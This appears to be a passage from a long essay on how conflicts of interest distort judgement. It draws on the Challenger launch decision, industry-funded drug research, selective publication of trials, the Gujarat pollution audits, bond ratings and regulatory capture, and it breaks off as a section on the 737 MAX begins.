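Officials also treated warning signs from earlier flights as evidence of safety. On one flight, gas had eroded an O-ring a third of its radius deep. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman replied that if a new bridge cracks a third of the way through a beam under its normal load, the design has failed, even if the bridge stays up. The O-rings were not supposed to erode at all, and nobody understood why some eroded more than others, so the next one could have eroded three times as deeply.

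### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol engineers in Utah learned that the forecast for launch time was 26°F, far below anything in their data. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, told them to prepare a recommendation and said this should be an engineering decision, not a programme management decision.

Thiokol raised its concerns in a telephone conference with Marshall at 5:45 p.m. Judson Lovingood, Marshall's deputy shuttle manager, understood the company to be recommending a delay. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, on the same call, heard only "some questions and issues". Lovingood advised Reinartz to alert the programme manager in Houston. Reinartz did not, and testified that the decision was his.

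In a second conference that evening, Thiokol presented charts and advised in writing against launching below 53°F. The company then asked for a private discussion off the line, during which its managers reversed the recommendation while its engineers continued to object. The senior officials who approved the launch never learned of the original advice or the engineers' continuing opposition, and the Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had. The Commission also points out in *The Silent Safety Program* that nobody had invited a safety or reliability engineer to the call.

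The engineers' case was weaker than it needed to be. The managers looked only at the temperatures of flights with O-ring damage, which showed no clear pattern. When the Commission later plotted these alongside the flights without damage, it found that all the coldest flights had suffered some damage, while most of the warmer ones had not. The records of the undamaged flights were available that night, and there is no sign that anyone left them out on purpose.

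### Gamble or gradual drift

*Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, summarises the Commission's verdict on the Challenger disaster as being that managers "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were dangerous. Only managers who knew would have been gambling with seven lives. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that they had not gambled in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, published on the disaster's tenth anniversary and discussed in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*.

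Vaughan called what happened the normalisation of deviance. Each time O-rings came back damaged, engineers and managers analysed the damage and recorded why they thought it was tolerable. They then came to expect that damage, and only something worse would alarm them. On her account, managers didn't calculate that the schedule was worth the risk, and they mostly followed NASA's rules. Waiving a launch constraint, for example, was an official procedure.

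Evidence of what people privately believed should help to show whether they knowingly gambled or drifted into accepting the risk, as it did for the bankers who bought houses before the crash. Here it favours Vaughan's account of drift. The Commission itself concluded from testimony and correspondence of the time that Marshall's project managers believed they had ample margin to fly with eroded O-rings. Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers who objected most strongly that night, testified that bench tests had given him a "comfort basis" for continuing to fly in normal conditions, so he had accepted many of the earlier steps before he opposed the launch.

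The managers' silence towards senior officials is harder to interpret. They may have hidden the problem because they knew it was damning, or left it out because they thought it was settled. If they reported other problems that they considered equally settled, leaving out only the alarming one would look like concealment.

A drift over several years also does not explain why Thiokol's managers reversed written advice in one evening. Vaughan answers that Marshall's reviews had always demanded hard data, and the engineers had little data on the effects of cold. But Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, testified that Marshall normally made the company prove it was ready to fly, and that night made it prove it wasn't. If he was right, Marshall reversed the burden of proof as soon as the evidence pointed to a delay.

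Normalisation alone doesn't explain why the standards kept shifting in favour of flying. Feynman found the same shift in the main engines. The original rule was to run two sample engines for twice the time that NASA wanted to certify. NASA later certified turbine blades for 1,375 seconds at full power, although inspectors had already found a crack at that running time. It eventually counted only a completely broken blade as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Feynman thought the criteria shifted because the engineering could not keep up with the launch schedule. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported the Commission's finding that NASA was cutting its safety programmes while "unrelenting pressure" for more flights grew. Vaughan also gave production pressure a large role, so a vested interest can determine which way standards drift even if nobody consciously trades safety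 for money.

But Feynman found no such loosening in the checks on the shuttle's flight software, although the programmers worked for the same agency under the same schedule. A separate group tested their code as a suspicious customer would, and treated every error it found as very serious. Even there, managers had recently suggested cutting back the tests, arguing that they were unnecessary so late in the shuttle's history.

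## How funding selects which experts and results survive

In the last version of the battery story, the firm got the verdict it wanted by hiring an engineer who already distrusted hot-room tests. Funders can influence a whole field in the same way, by choosing which honest researchers get to do more research and which honest results reach other people.

### The heart-rhythm drugs

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes how this happened with drugs for irregular heartbeats. Irregular beats set off most heart attacks, so a drug that suppressed them seemed likely to prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown, the Harvard professor who proposed this in 1979, warned that the drugs could make the irregularity worse and thought that the vast majority of patients needed no treatment. His group treated only high-risk patients and judged the drugs by whether patients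 died.

Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle were more enthusiastic. They judged a drug by whether it suppressed irregular heartbeats, which takes days or weeks to measure. Measuring its effect on deaths takes years and costs far more. Suppression of irregular heartbeats was a surrogate endpoint, a quick measure that stands in for the outcome people care about.

Drug companies sought out researchers like Morganroth and Winkle as academic partners. They also arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should evaluate these drugs. One speaker there called measuring deaths "unreasonably expensive". Researchers with other views attended but did not get to present them. Industry-funded researchers published many papers, and later wrote textbooks and sat on FDA panels. By the mid-1980s, researchers without industry money were using the quick measure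 too.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, a large randomised trial, finally counted deaths and reported in 1989 that the drugs greatly increased them. Doctors had been prescribing the drugs widely, and by one estimate this had killed tens of thousands of people, if not hundreds of thousands.

Holman and Bruner call this process industrial selection. An industry funds researchers whose methods already give results it likes, and so changes what the field believes without changing any researcher's mind. They point out that Morganroth recommended much the same methods in 1986 as he had in 1978, before he worked with industry. Many industry-funded researchers also played leading roles in the trial that exposed the danger, which would be surprising if they were trying to protect a product.

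Industry money may also have had effects beyond selecting researchers. Winkle had industry funding at first, but after he noticed a potentially deadly side effect and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. This was selection too, but anyone who heard about it also learned that looking for side effects could end their funding. Morganroth's views stayed the same, but that doesn't show that money had no effect on them. If signs of danger were appearing in those years, a researcher with no stake might have changed his mind, as Winkle did.

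### A field of incorruptible scientists

Holman and Bruner built a computer model in which no researcher can be corrupted by money. It simulates 20 researchers who choose between two options, such as giving patients a drug or leaving them untreated. The drug's true success rate is 45%, compared with 50% for no treatment. In each round, every researcher tries the option she thinks is better on a number of patients. She then updates her opinion by Bayes' rule, using her own results and those of the colleagues she is in contact with.

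Researchers in the model differ in their methods. One may count a patient as a success when the irregular beats stop, and another only when the patient survives. The model therefore gives each researcher her own success rate for each option, drawn at random from around the true value. As a result, some methods make the drug look better than it is, and a few make it look better than no treatment. Researchers also study different numbers of patients, from 50 to 100 a round.

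Occasionally a newcomer replaces one of the researchers and learns her methods from another, most likely one who runs many trials. A company looks for researchers whose methods make the drug look better than it is by more than a set margin, and pays them to run extra trials. It asks for nothing else, and the researchers don't take the money into account when they form their opinions.

The payments let funded researchers produce more of the evidence that everyone else sees and train more of the next generation. Suppose that a newcomer replaces a researcher who retires, that the 19 who remain each run 75 trials a round, and that five of them use a flattering method. The newcomer has a 26% chance of learning that method. If the company pays each of the five for another 100 trials, the chance rises to 45%. The process repeats with every retirement, and each newcomer who learns the flattering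 method can qualify for funding in turn.

In the simulations, even small payments made the field significantly less likely to settle on the better option, and larger payments made it less likely still. The payments had no effect when all the researchers used the same methods, because the company then had no reason to favor one researcher over another. But a field with very varied methods often failed to settle on the better option even without a company, since chance alone could spread a bad method.

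Public funding can make this problem worse. Holman and Bruner added to their model an agency that funds any researcher who runs more than 75 trials a round. When the agency counted industry-funded trials, it made things worse, because the researchers the company favoured also qualified for public grants. When it ignored those trials, the field did much better. In the real case, many of the industry-funded researchers also had grants from the US National Institutes of Health.

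The model shows that selection alone can mislead a field, but not how often this happens. It also leaves out an important safeguard, because nobody in it can discover that a method is faulty, as cardiologists eventually did. Still, the field in the model reaches the wrong answer even though everyone is equally honest. This answers a common complaint, made in 2016 by three scientists writing from an industry perspective, that distrust of industry research is "completely irrational" because scientists in industry, government and universities have the same training and ethics. Rules that protect whistleblowers or researchers' freedom to publish would not help in the model, since nobody in it has done anything wrong.

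A funder can select topics as well as methods. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, give the example of Wilhelm Hueper, whose sound research correctly linked asbestos to lung cancer. The tobacco industry's research committee supported him because his work gave it another cause of lung cancer to point to. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*, a review of industry's role in health research, describes a similar pattern in projects sponsored by the food industry, of which 40% focused on lack of exercise and only 10% on highly processed food. The same kind of selection could affect AI researchers who need a developer's money or computers.

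### Passing on only the convenient studies

An interested party doesn't have to fund any research if it can choose which studies other people hear about. Weatherall and colleagues modelled this too, with the tobacco industry's campaigns in mind. In their model, scientists compare an old treatment, which everyone knows works half the time, with a new one that is in fact slightly better. Policy makers, who run no studies, start out sceptical of the new treatment and revise their opinions by Bayes' rule as they hear results from some of the scientists.

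The last character is a propagandist who wants policy makers to prefer the old treatment. It sees every study, and each round it passes on to them all those in which the new treatment happened to do badly. It fabricates nothing and has no contact with the scientists. In many of the simulations, all the scientists became convinced that the new treatment was better, while the policy makers became almost certain that the old one was.

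Suppose that the new treatment succeeds 55% of the time, and that 20 scientists each test it on 10 patients. Each study has a 26% chance of showing success in fewer than half its patients, so the propagandist has about five such studies to share each round.

The policy maker is deciding whether the new treatment's success rate is 55% or 45%. Each success she hears about multiplies the odds in favour of 55% by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, and each failure divides them by the same number. Her judgement therefore shifts only with how many more successes than failures she hears about. An average study has 5.5 successes and 4.5 failures, a balance of +1. The studies the propagandist picks have about 3.5 successes and 6.5 failures each, a balance of −3, and their combined balance is about −16 a round. She therefore has to hear directly from at least 16 of the 20 scientists to be drawn towards the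 truth on average.

She is misled partly because she counts a study twice if she hears about it from both the scientist and the propagandist. If she could recognise the repeats, nine scientists would be enough. Weatherall and colleagues also ran their simulations without double counting, and found that the propagandist had less influence but the pattern was much the same.

Larger studies help her far more. If each scientist tests 100 patients, the chance that fewer than half do well falls to about 13%. The propagandist gets two or three studies a round, and their combined balance is still about −16. But an average honest study now has a balance of +10, so she needs to hear from only two of the 20 scientists to outweigh the propagandist's studies.

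Having more scientists in the field does not necessarily help the policy maker. If she can follow the work of only ten, each additional scientist gives the propagandist more chance misleading results to choose from, while she learns nothing more. A long scientific debate can also do harm for the same reason. When the propagandist is winning, each extra round of honest research moves the policy maker further from the truth.

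### Why a sponsor who wants doubt prefers small studies

Now suppose the sponsor runs its own studies, with enough money for 1,000 patients, and publishes only those in which fewer than half the patients do well on the new treatment. A single study of all 1,000 has less than one chance in a thousand of producing that result, so the sponsor will almost certainly have nothing to publish. Ten studies of 100 patients should produce one or two it can publish. A hundred studies of 10 patients should produce 26, covering 260 patients, of whom only about 35% did well. Without any data being fabricated, readers would see a large and consistent body of evidence that the new treatment is worse than the old one.

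In this version of the model, Weatherall and colleagues found that the sponsor always did best by splitting its patients into the smallest possible studies. They suggest that public funders should instead pay for a few large studies. But they think a sponsor is often better off passing on other people's unlucky results than running its own studies. These results cost the sponsor nothing, and readers can't dismiss them as industry research.

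The policy makers in the model are rather naive, because they never ask why they are hearing about a particular study. Somebody who knew that the sponsor had run 100 studies, and that only the 26 published ones had gone badly, would draw the opposite conclusion. If the new treatment really succeeded only 45% of the time, about 50 of the 100 studies should have gone badly, so 26 bad results are strong evidence that it works. The published studies are misleading only because readers don't know how many others the sponsor ran.

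### The funding effect

The funding effect is the tendency of studies to favour the party that funded them more than other studies do. Medicine has by far the best evidence on how much results depend on who paid. A company that wants to sell a drug can hold back the studies in which the drug did badly.

In 2012, Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, combined 48 studies of drug and medical device trials. Industry-funded trials were 1.32 times as likely as others to report a positive outcome (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 1.44), according to *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*. If half of independent trials were positive, about two-thirds of industry trials would be. Lundh and colleagues updated the review in 2017 to include 75 studies, which between them compared more than 8,000 trials. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical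 Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* says that the update reached the same or similar results as earlier reviews.

The 2012 review found no difference between the two groups in the usual ratings of how well a trial guards against bias, so a reader who checks whether a trial was competently run may find nothing wrong with it. One explanation the review did find was that some industry papers had conclusions that their data didn't justify.

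The effect also appears outside medicine. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) discusses an analysis of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favourable conclusion were four to eight times higher when the manufacturer paid for the study. None of the 16 intervention studies funded only by industry reported an unfavourable result, compared with seven of the other 19. But the effect is not universal. Of eleven studies that looked for it in surgery, five found it and six did not, although most of the eleven had not searched for trials systematically.

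All these figures could have an innocent explanation. A drug company tests many substances cheaply and drops the ones that look useless, so the drugs that reach an expensive trial should mostly work. A public agency may prefer to fund trials of treatments that nobody is sure about. Industry trials would then have more positive results even if every trial was fair and every result was published. A simple comparison of industry trials with other trials can't rule this out.

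### What the regulator saw and what the journals printed

One way around the problem is to compare two accounts of the same trials, so that the quality of the drug makes no difference. Companies seeking FDA approval for a drug must register the trials they will rely on, say in advance how they will analyse them, and hand over the raw data. For *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and looked for each trial in the medical journals.

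The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of them. Of the other 36, which the FDA had judged negative or questionable, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and only three were published as negative or questionable. As a result, 94% of the trials in the journals appeared positive, whereas the FDA had judged 51% of all the trials positive.

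The missing results also gave doctors reason to think the drugs worked better than they did. Turner and colleagues measured each drug's effect as the gap between patients on the drug and patients on a placebo, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients vary. The drugs beat placebo in both sets of data, but the overall effect was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, about a third larger. If patients' scores follow a bell curve, the average patient on the drug did better than 62% of placebo patients according to the FDA's data, and 66% according to the journals.

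Unpublished trials seem to account for a little over half of the exaggeration. When Turner and colleagues used the FDA's figures for only the trials that were published in a journal, the effect was 0.37. The rest of the gap, from 0.37 to 0.41, comes from differences between the FDA's and the journals' figures for those trials.

The published and unpublished trials were nearly the same size, with medians of 153 and 146 patients, so small trials were not the main cause of the exaggeration. The study does not show who was responsible, since companies may not have submitted the disappointing trials, or journals may have rejected them. A similar comparison for anxiety disorders, reported in The Pharmaceutical Journal, found a smaller exaggeration, of 15%. Journals published 40 of the 41 positive anxiety trials but only nine of the 16 negative ones.

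### The same drugs under different sponsors

Turner and colleagues show that disappointing trials disappeared, but not whether this depended on who paid for them. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, answers this by comparing trials that tested the same drugs but had different sponsors. Wyeth, for example, made the antidepressant Effexor, which competed with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone paid for, and in one of the three trials with other funding.

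Oostrom collected 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, with 1,215 treatment arms (groups of patients on a particular drug or a placebo). Oostrom counted a drug as sponsored if its maker or marketer had funded the trial or had ties to one of its authors. In trials that compared the antidepressant paroxetine with a placebo, 47% of patients responded to the drug and 31% to the placebo when the drug was sponsored, a gap of 16 percentage points. When it was not sponsored, 25% responded to the drug and 23% to the placebo, a gap of two points.

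Over the whole sample, sponsorship raised a drug's advantage over its comparator by 0.17 standard deviations, compared with an average advantage of 0.35. (These are standard deviations across trial arms, not patients, so they aren't comparable with Turner and colleagues' figures.) Sponsorship also made a drug 28 percentage points more likely to be the best in its trial, compared with an average of 39%.

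The objection that firms fund better products is partly right. Oostrom found that the drugs companies test are more effective than those governments and academics test, and that companies test them against weaker competitors. Studies that ignore these differences will get the size of the funding effect wrong. But neither difference can explain a gap in results that remains when trials compare the same drug with the same competitor.

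Timing could still explain some of the effect, because companies run more of the early trials and a drug approved on a lucky early result will tend to look worse later. When Oostrom adjusted for how long before or after approval each trial took place, the effect fell from 0.17 to 0.14. It was larger, at 0.25, in comparisons that involved only industry-funded trials, where companies on both sides had a reason to want a win. The effect should have vanished there if the cause were that companies run trials differently from universities.

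The evidence has weaknesses, however. Sponsors weren't randomly assigned to trials, so the trials may differ in ways the published reports don't mention. The effect for antipsychotics alone was 0.09, which could be due to chance. When Oostrom gave trials with more patients more weight, the overall effect fell to 0.10, so the distortion seems smaller in larger trials.

### Where the results tilt

A sponsor can influence a result before the trial begins by choosing what to compare the drug with, since almost any active drug looks good next to a weak one. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared the company's drug with a placebo, with another of the company's own drugs, or with a different dose of the same drug. Such trials may be sound, but a doctor can't learn from them whether a rival's drug is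 better.

The choice of dose and patients can also affect a trial's result. A rival drug will look useless if the dose is too low, and hard to tolerate if it is too high. Oostrom describes a dispute over St John's wort, a herbal remedy for depression. In 1996 an independent review found that it worked better than a placebo for mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, later funded a trial that found the herb ineffective for major depression. The trial's report criticised the earlier studies for using inadequate doses of the antidepressants they compared it with. Critics replied that its patients were seriously depressed, and that even the herb's advocates didn't claim it worked for such patients. Both objections could be right, so an honest reader could side with either.

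Those running a trial can also choose its outcome measure, either beforehand, as with the irregular heartbeats, or after seeing the data. The 11 antidepressant trials that Turner and colleagues found misleadingly presented as positive had all failed on the measure the company had named in advance. Each paper reported another, more favourable result as if it were the main one. Two papers gave the failed measure less prominence, and nine omitted it.

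Finally, the sponsor can leave a whole trial unpublished. Oostrom estimated how much of the funding effect each route explains. Differences in trial length, size, dose and the patients' age, sex and severity of illness explained only about 4% of it, although the estimate is so imprecise that the true share could be close to half. Unpublished trials appeared to explain far more. Sponsored arms with better results were clearly more likely to be published in a journal, but results made little difference for unsponsored arms.

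To estimate how much of the funding effect is due to missing trials, Oostrom had to guess what those trials would have shown. Only 23% of 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010 had results in the sample, which suggests that about three trials are missing for every one with known results. If the missing trials resembled the few unpublished ones that researchers have obtained, including them would remove between 50% and 90% of the funding effect. That is a large assumption, because the trials nobody has obtained may be different.

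### What registration changed

If unpublished trials are the main problem, readers need to know how many trials were run. In 2005 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors began refusing papers on clinical trials unless the researchers had publicly registered the trial before enrolling patients. A 2007 US law also required researchers to report the results of many trials.

Oostrom estimates that the funding effect shrank from 0.22 standard deviations in trials published up to 2005 to about 0.07 afterwards. The effect was close to zero in registered trials, but these made up only 12% of the sample, so that result is much less certain.

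In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison of FDA files and journals for four newer antidepressants, using 30 trials with 13,747 patients. Journals accurately reported 47% of these drugs' negative trials (seven of 15), up from 11% for the older drugs. Journals exaggerated the newer drugs' effect by 0.05, half the 0.10 for the older drugs. But the newer drugs' true effect was also smaller, at 0.24, so the journals still made them look about a fifth better than they were.

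Trials of two of the drugs suggest that registration helped get negative results published. The antidepressant vilazodone had five negative trials. Turner and colleagues list no public registration for any of them, and none was published in a journal. Vortioxetine had four negative trials, all of which were registered and published in journals. However, different companies developed the two drugs, and nine trials are far too few to separate the effect of registration from that of a company's publication practices.

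The reporting law also came in during the same years, and expectations about openness rose. Trials became much larger too, with a median of about 440 patients for the newer antidepressants, compared with about 148 for the older ones. In Weatherall and colleagues' model, larger studies produce fewer misleading results to select from, so some of the improvement might have happened without registration.

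Enforcement has also been weak. Oostrom cites estimates that fewer than half of the trials covered by the law complied, and a 2020 report that the authorities had never fined anyone. Researchers can still leave a registered trial unreported, but readers can see that the results are missing. If the results are published, readers can compare the outcome in the paper with the one the researchers named beforehand.

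Registration does much less to prevent industrial selection. Companies could have registered every heart-rhythm trial in advance, named suppression of irregular beats as the outcome, and published all the results. The drugs would still have looked effective, because they did suppress irregular beats. Doctors didn't learn that the drugs were killing patients until a large trial used death as its outcome.

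## What happens when the party being checked pays the checker

A doctor who doesn't trust a company's account of its own drug can at least look for other trials. In many industries, though, outsiders have only a report from a checker, such as an auditor, a rating agency or a test laboratory. The firm being checked usually chooses the checker, pays the fee, and can hire someone else next year.

### Why lenient checkers keep their clients

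Suppose every battery maker must have an outside laboratory test its product once a year. Half the laboratories are strict and fail an unsafe battery nine times in ten, while the other half are lenient and fail it three times in ten. All of them sincerely believe in their methods. A firm with an unsafe battery picks a laboratory at random, stays with it after a pass, and picks again at random after a fail.

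In the first year, unsafe batteries pass 40% of the time. A firm with a strict laboratory has a 45% chance of moving to a lenient one the next year (0.9 × 0.5), while a firm with a lenient laboratory has only a 15% chance of moving the other way. The lenient laboratories therefore end up with three-quarters of this business, and unsafe batteries pass 55% of the time, even though nobody has taken a bribe or changed their mind. In practice, the strict laboratories would also notice that they were losing clients, which would give them a reason to relax their standards.

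Opinion shopping is a different problem, in which the client collects several opinions and publishes only the best one. If the firm sent its unsafe battery to three laboratories in the first year, the chance of at least one pass would be 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, even if no laboratory cared about future business. Requiring the firm to disclose every opinion it asked for would largely fix this, much as trial registration exposes missing trials. But disclosure wouldn't affect a firm that asks one lenient laboratory every year and publishes every result.

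### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what happens when the client loses this power. They worked with the Gujarat Pollution Control Board in India. Since 1996, the state had required plants with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visited three times a year, measured the pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the Board.

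Each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee. The system had strong safeguards on paper. An audit firm could check the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the Board could withdraw the firm's certificate for false reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported. Plants, auditors and the Board all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable.

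The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose 233 plants to join a new system and left the other 240 in the old one, according to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*. In the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund, regardless of what the auditor reported. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the researchers paid the most accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

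Near the end, the colleges also repeated measurements at some of the plants in the old system. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust) from their boilers, but the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors had put 73% of plants in a narrow band just under the limit, where the colleges found only 19%. If plants had been aiming for that band to save money on filters, the colleges' readings would have bunched there as well. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

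Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a false pass. They still reported some, and put 39% of plants in the band just under the particulate limit, compared with 14% in the colleges' readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. These firms reported more violations at the plants the researchers had assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

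The plants responded by cutting average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports as a 28% reduction. But nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly rose. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimated reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

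The Board's penalties probably explain this pattern, because an honest audit gave a plant reason to clean up only if the Board was likely to act on it. When the Board's own inspectors found pollution slightly above the limit, it threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities less than 10% of the time. When they found pollution more than ten times the limit, it did so over 70% of the time.

### Which part of the reform worked

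The experiment measured only the combined effect of random assignment, fixed pay and repeat measurements, because every plant in the new system got all three. There were too few plants to test each part separately.

The evidence on paying auditors for accuracy is weaker. Reported pollution at plants in the new system had been falling as they cleaned up, but it rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when that payment began. Duflo and colleagues take this as a sign that the payment made auditors more honest. But no comparable group went without the payment that year, so another change at the same time could explain the rise.

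The parts also seem to depend on each other. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing numbers. If plants still chose their auditors, an auditor would still gain from being known as lenient, even if some readings were repeated. An auditor assigned at random but paid 24,000 rupees couldn't afford to do the work.

Gujarat changed its auditing rules in 2015. J-PAL reports that software now assigns the auditors at random and that plants pay a fixed price. The industry still pays for the audits, but a plant can't use its payment to get a better report.

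India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules that also call for random assignment. But the rules list audits assigned by a project's owner among an auditor's duties, and they leave fees to later guidelines. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules bar auditors from having financial ties to the firms they audit but don't address the conflict of interest created by how auditors are paid.

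### Bond ratings before and after the issuer paid

Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. They used to charge the investors who read the ratings, but the biggest agencies switched to charging the companies that issue the bonds. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used the four years in between as a natural experiment.

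"Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?" compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose to match Moody's. A change in the economy can't easily explain this, because it should have affected Moody's ratings of the same bonds too.

The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a category. In their summary of the study, Jiang and colleagues estimate that the rise lowered the interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points, which saved an issuer around $51,000 a year in 1974. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

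But higher ratings can also be more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examines the same switch and finds that agencies paid by issuers became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting defaults. Their more optimistic ratings also predicted higher profits. The proposed explanation is that a company tells an agency it pays things it would not tell other agencies. On this view, S&P had been too harsh on some bonds because it knew too little about them.

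The two studies may both be right, since an agency could learn more from its clients and still rate them too favourably. Jiang and colleagues found that only certain bonds benefited, which suggests a conflict of interest, although private information may also matter most for risky bonds. Nobody can repeat a bond rating the way the colleges repeated a pollution reading, so it is harder to know what the right rating was.

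Default rates can partly test whether better ratings reflect lower risk. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies with longer relationships with a rating agency had better ratings than otherwise similar companies, but did not default less often. If the agency had simply learned that its long-standing clients were safer than they looked, those clients should have defaulted less.

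### What the checkers privately believed

The Gujarat auditors who skipped their measurements must have known their numbers were invented. Financial auditors more often face questions on which honest professionals disagree, and they may come to believe the answer that suits the client.

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports an experiment in which 139 auditors at a large American accounting firm judged five hypothetical cases where the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others. The gap appeared even though nobody was paying the auditors to favour the company and they had good reason to be careful. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen,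 which shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and they had signed a consent form headed "Auditor independence and bias".

The difference was modest, however, and a second measure, the auditors' own valuations of the items, showed no statistically clear effect. The experiment also doesn't show what the auditors privately believed. To test that, Moore and colleagues ran a study with paid volunteers, most of them young adults recruited around two universities. Some acted as agents for the buyer or the seller of a company. After advising their clients, they privately told the experimenters what they thought the company was worth, and could earn $3 for coming close to an expert panel's estimate, which was $14 million.

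Sellers' agents privately estimated $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents $9.8 million. The gap did not clearly depend on whether agents earned a fixed fee, a share of the client's gains, or a reward the client could choose to give afterwards. With only 56 agents across the three arrangements, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay. But it suggests that working for one side can bias people even when they gain nothing if that side wins.

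The agents knew they were biased but not by how much. In a follow-up experiment, sellers' agents thought their role had raised their estimates by $1.1 million, but those estimates were $2.4 million above the experts'. More than half of all agents bet that their estimate was within $1.5 million of the experts', and only a quarter were right.

These volunteers had been advocates before they had to be impartial, whereas an auditor is supposed to be impartial from the start. Still, the results suggest that a fixed fee may not be enough if the checker thinks she works for the client. The Gujarat reform changed this too, because the plants no longer hired the auditors.

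### When a public regulator serves the industry

Some public regulators also depend on fees from the firms they supervise, and those that compete for these firms have much the same incentives as a Gujarat auditor. Before the financial crisis, the US Office of Thrift Supervision was one of several federal agencies that supervised banks. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, writes that it apparently tried to attract fee-paying banks by promising lax regulation. It also let one bank, IndyMac, backdate an injection of capital so that its finances looked stronger than they were.

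The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of why regulators serve industry in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries often want regulation because the state can keep out competitors and hold up prices, and that politicians supply it in return for votes and money. The public loses because each person has little at stake. If a rule costs ten million customers $3 each and gives five firms $6 million each, the firms will hire lobbyists, but few customers will spend time fighting over $3.

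Kwak thinks this leaves out officials who sincerely want to serve the public. He argues that the financial industry persuaded many of them that deregulation was good for everyone, and not only through evidence. According to ProMarket's summary of his argument, regulators are more likely to adopt the views of people they see as part of their own group, people they look up to, and people they know socially. Regulators can be captured in this way without bribes or the hope of a better job, and they would probably be sincere in denying it.

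Capture is also very hard to prove. Kwak gives the example of Barbara Smiley, a Californian who sued Citibank over credit card late fees. During the case, the bank's federal regulator proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest, which meant that Citibank had to obey only the law of South Dakota, where its card business was based. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator and Citibank won. The regulator's rule looks like capture, but one can also argue that sparing banks from fifty sets of state rules makes credit cheaper. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), Kwak concedes that regulators' decisions always have several possible causes and that data on their social ties are scarce.

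Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that people often allege capture on very little evidence. An often-cited example is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the new railroad commission, predicting that it would side with the railroads more as it got older. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter shows only what one interested lawyer predicted, not what the commission did. They accept that capture is real but think institutions can limit it, and they object to treating every case as an argument for abolishing the regulator.

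### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough specialists to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do much of the checking. They are supposed to represent the FAA, but the manufacturer pays them and manages their careers.

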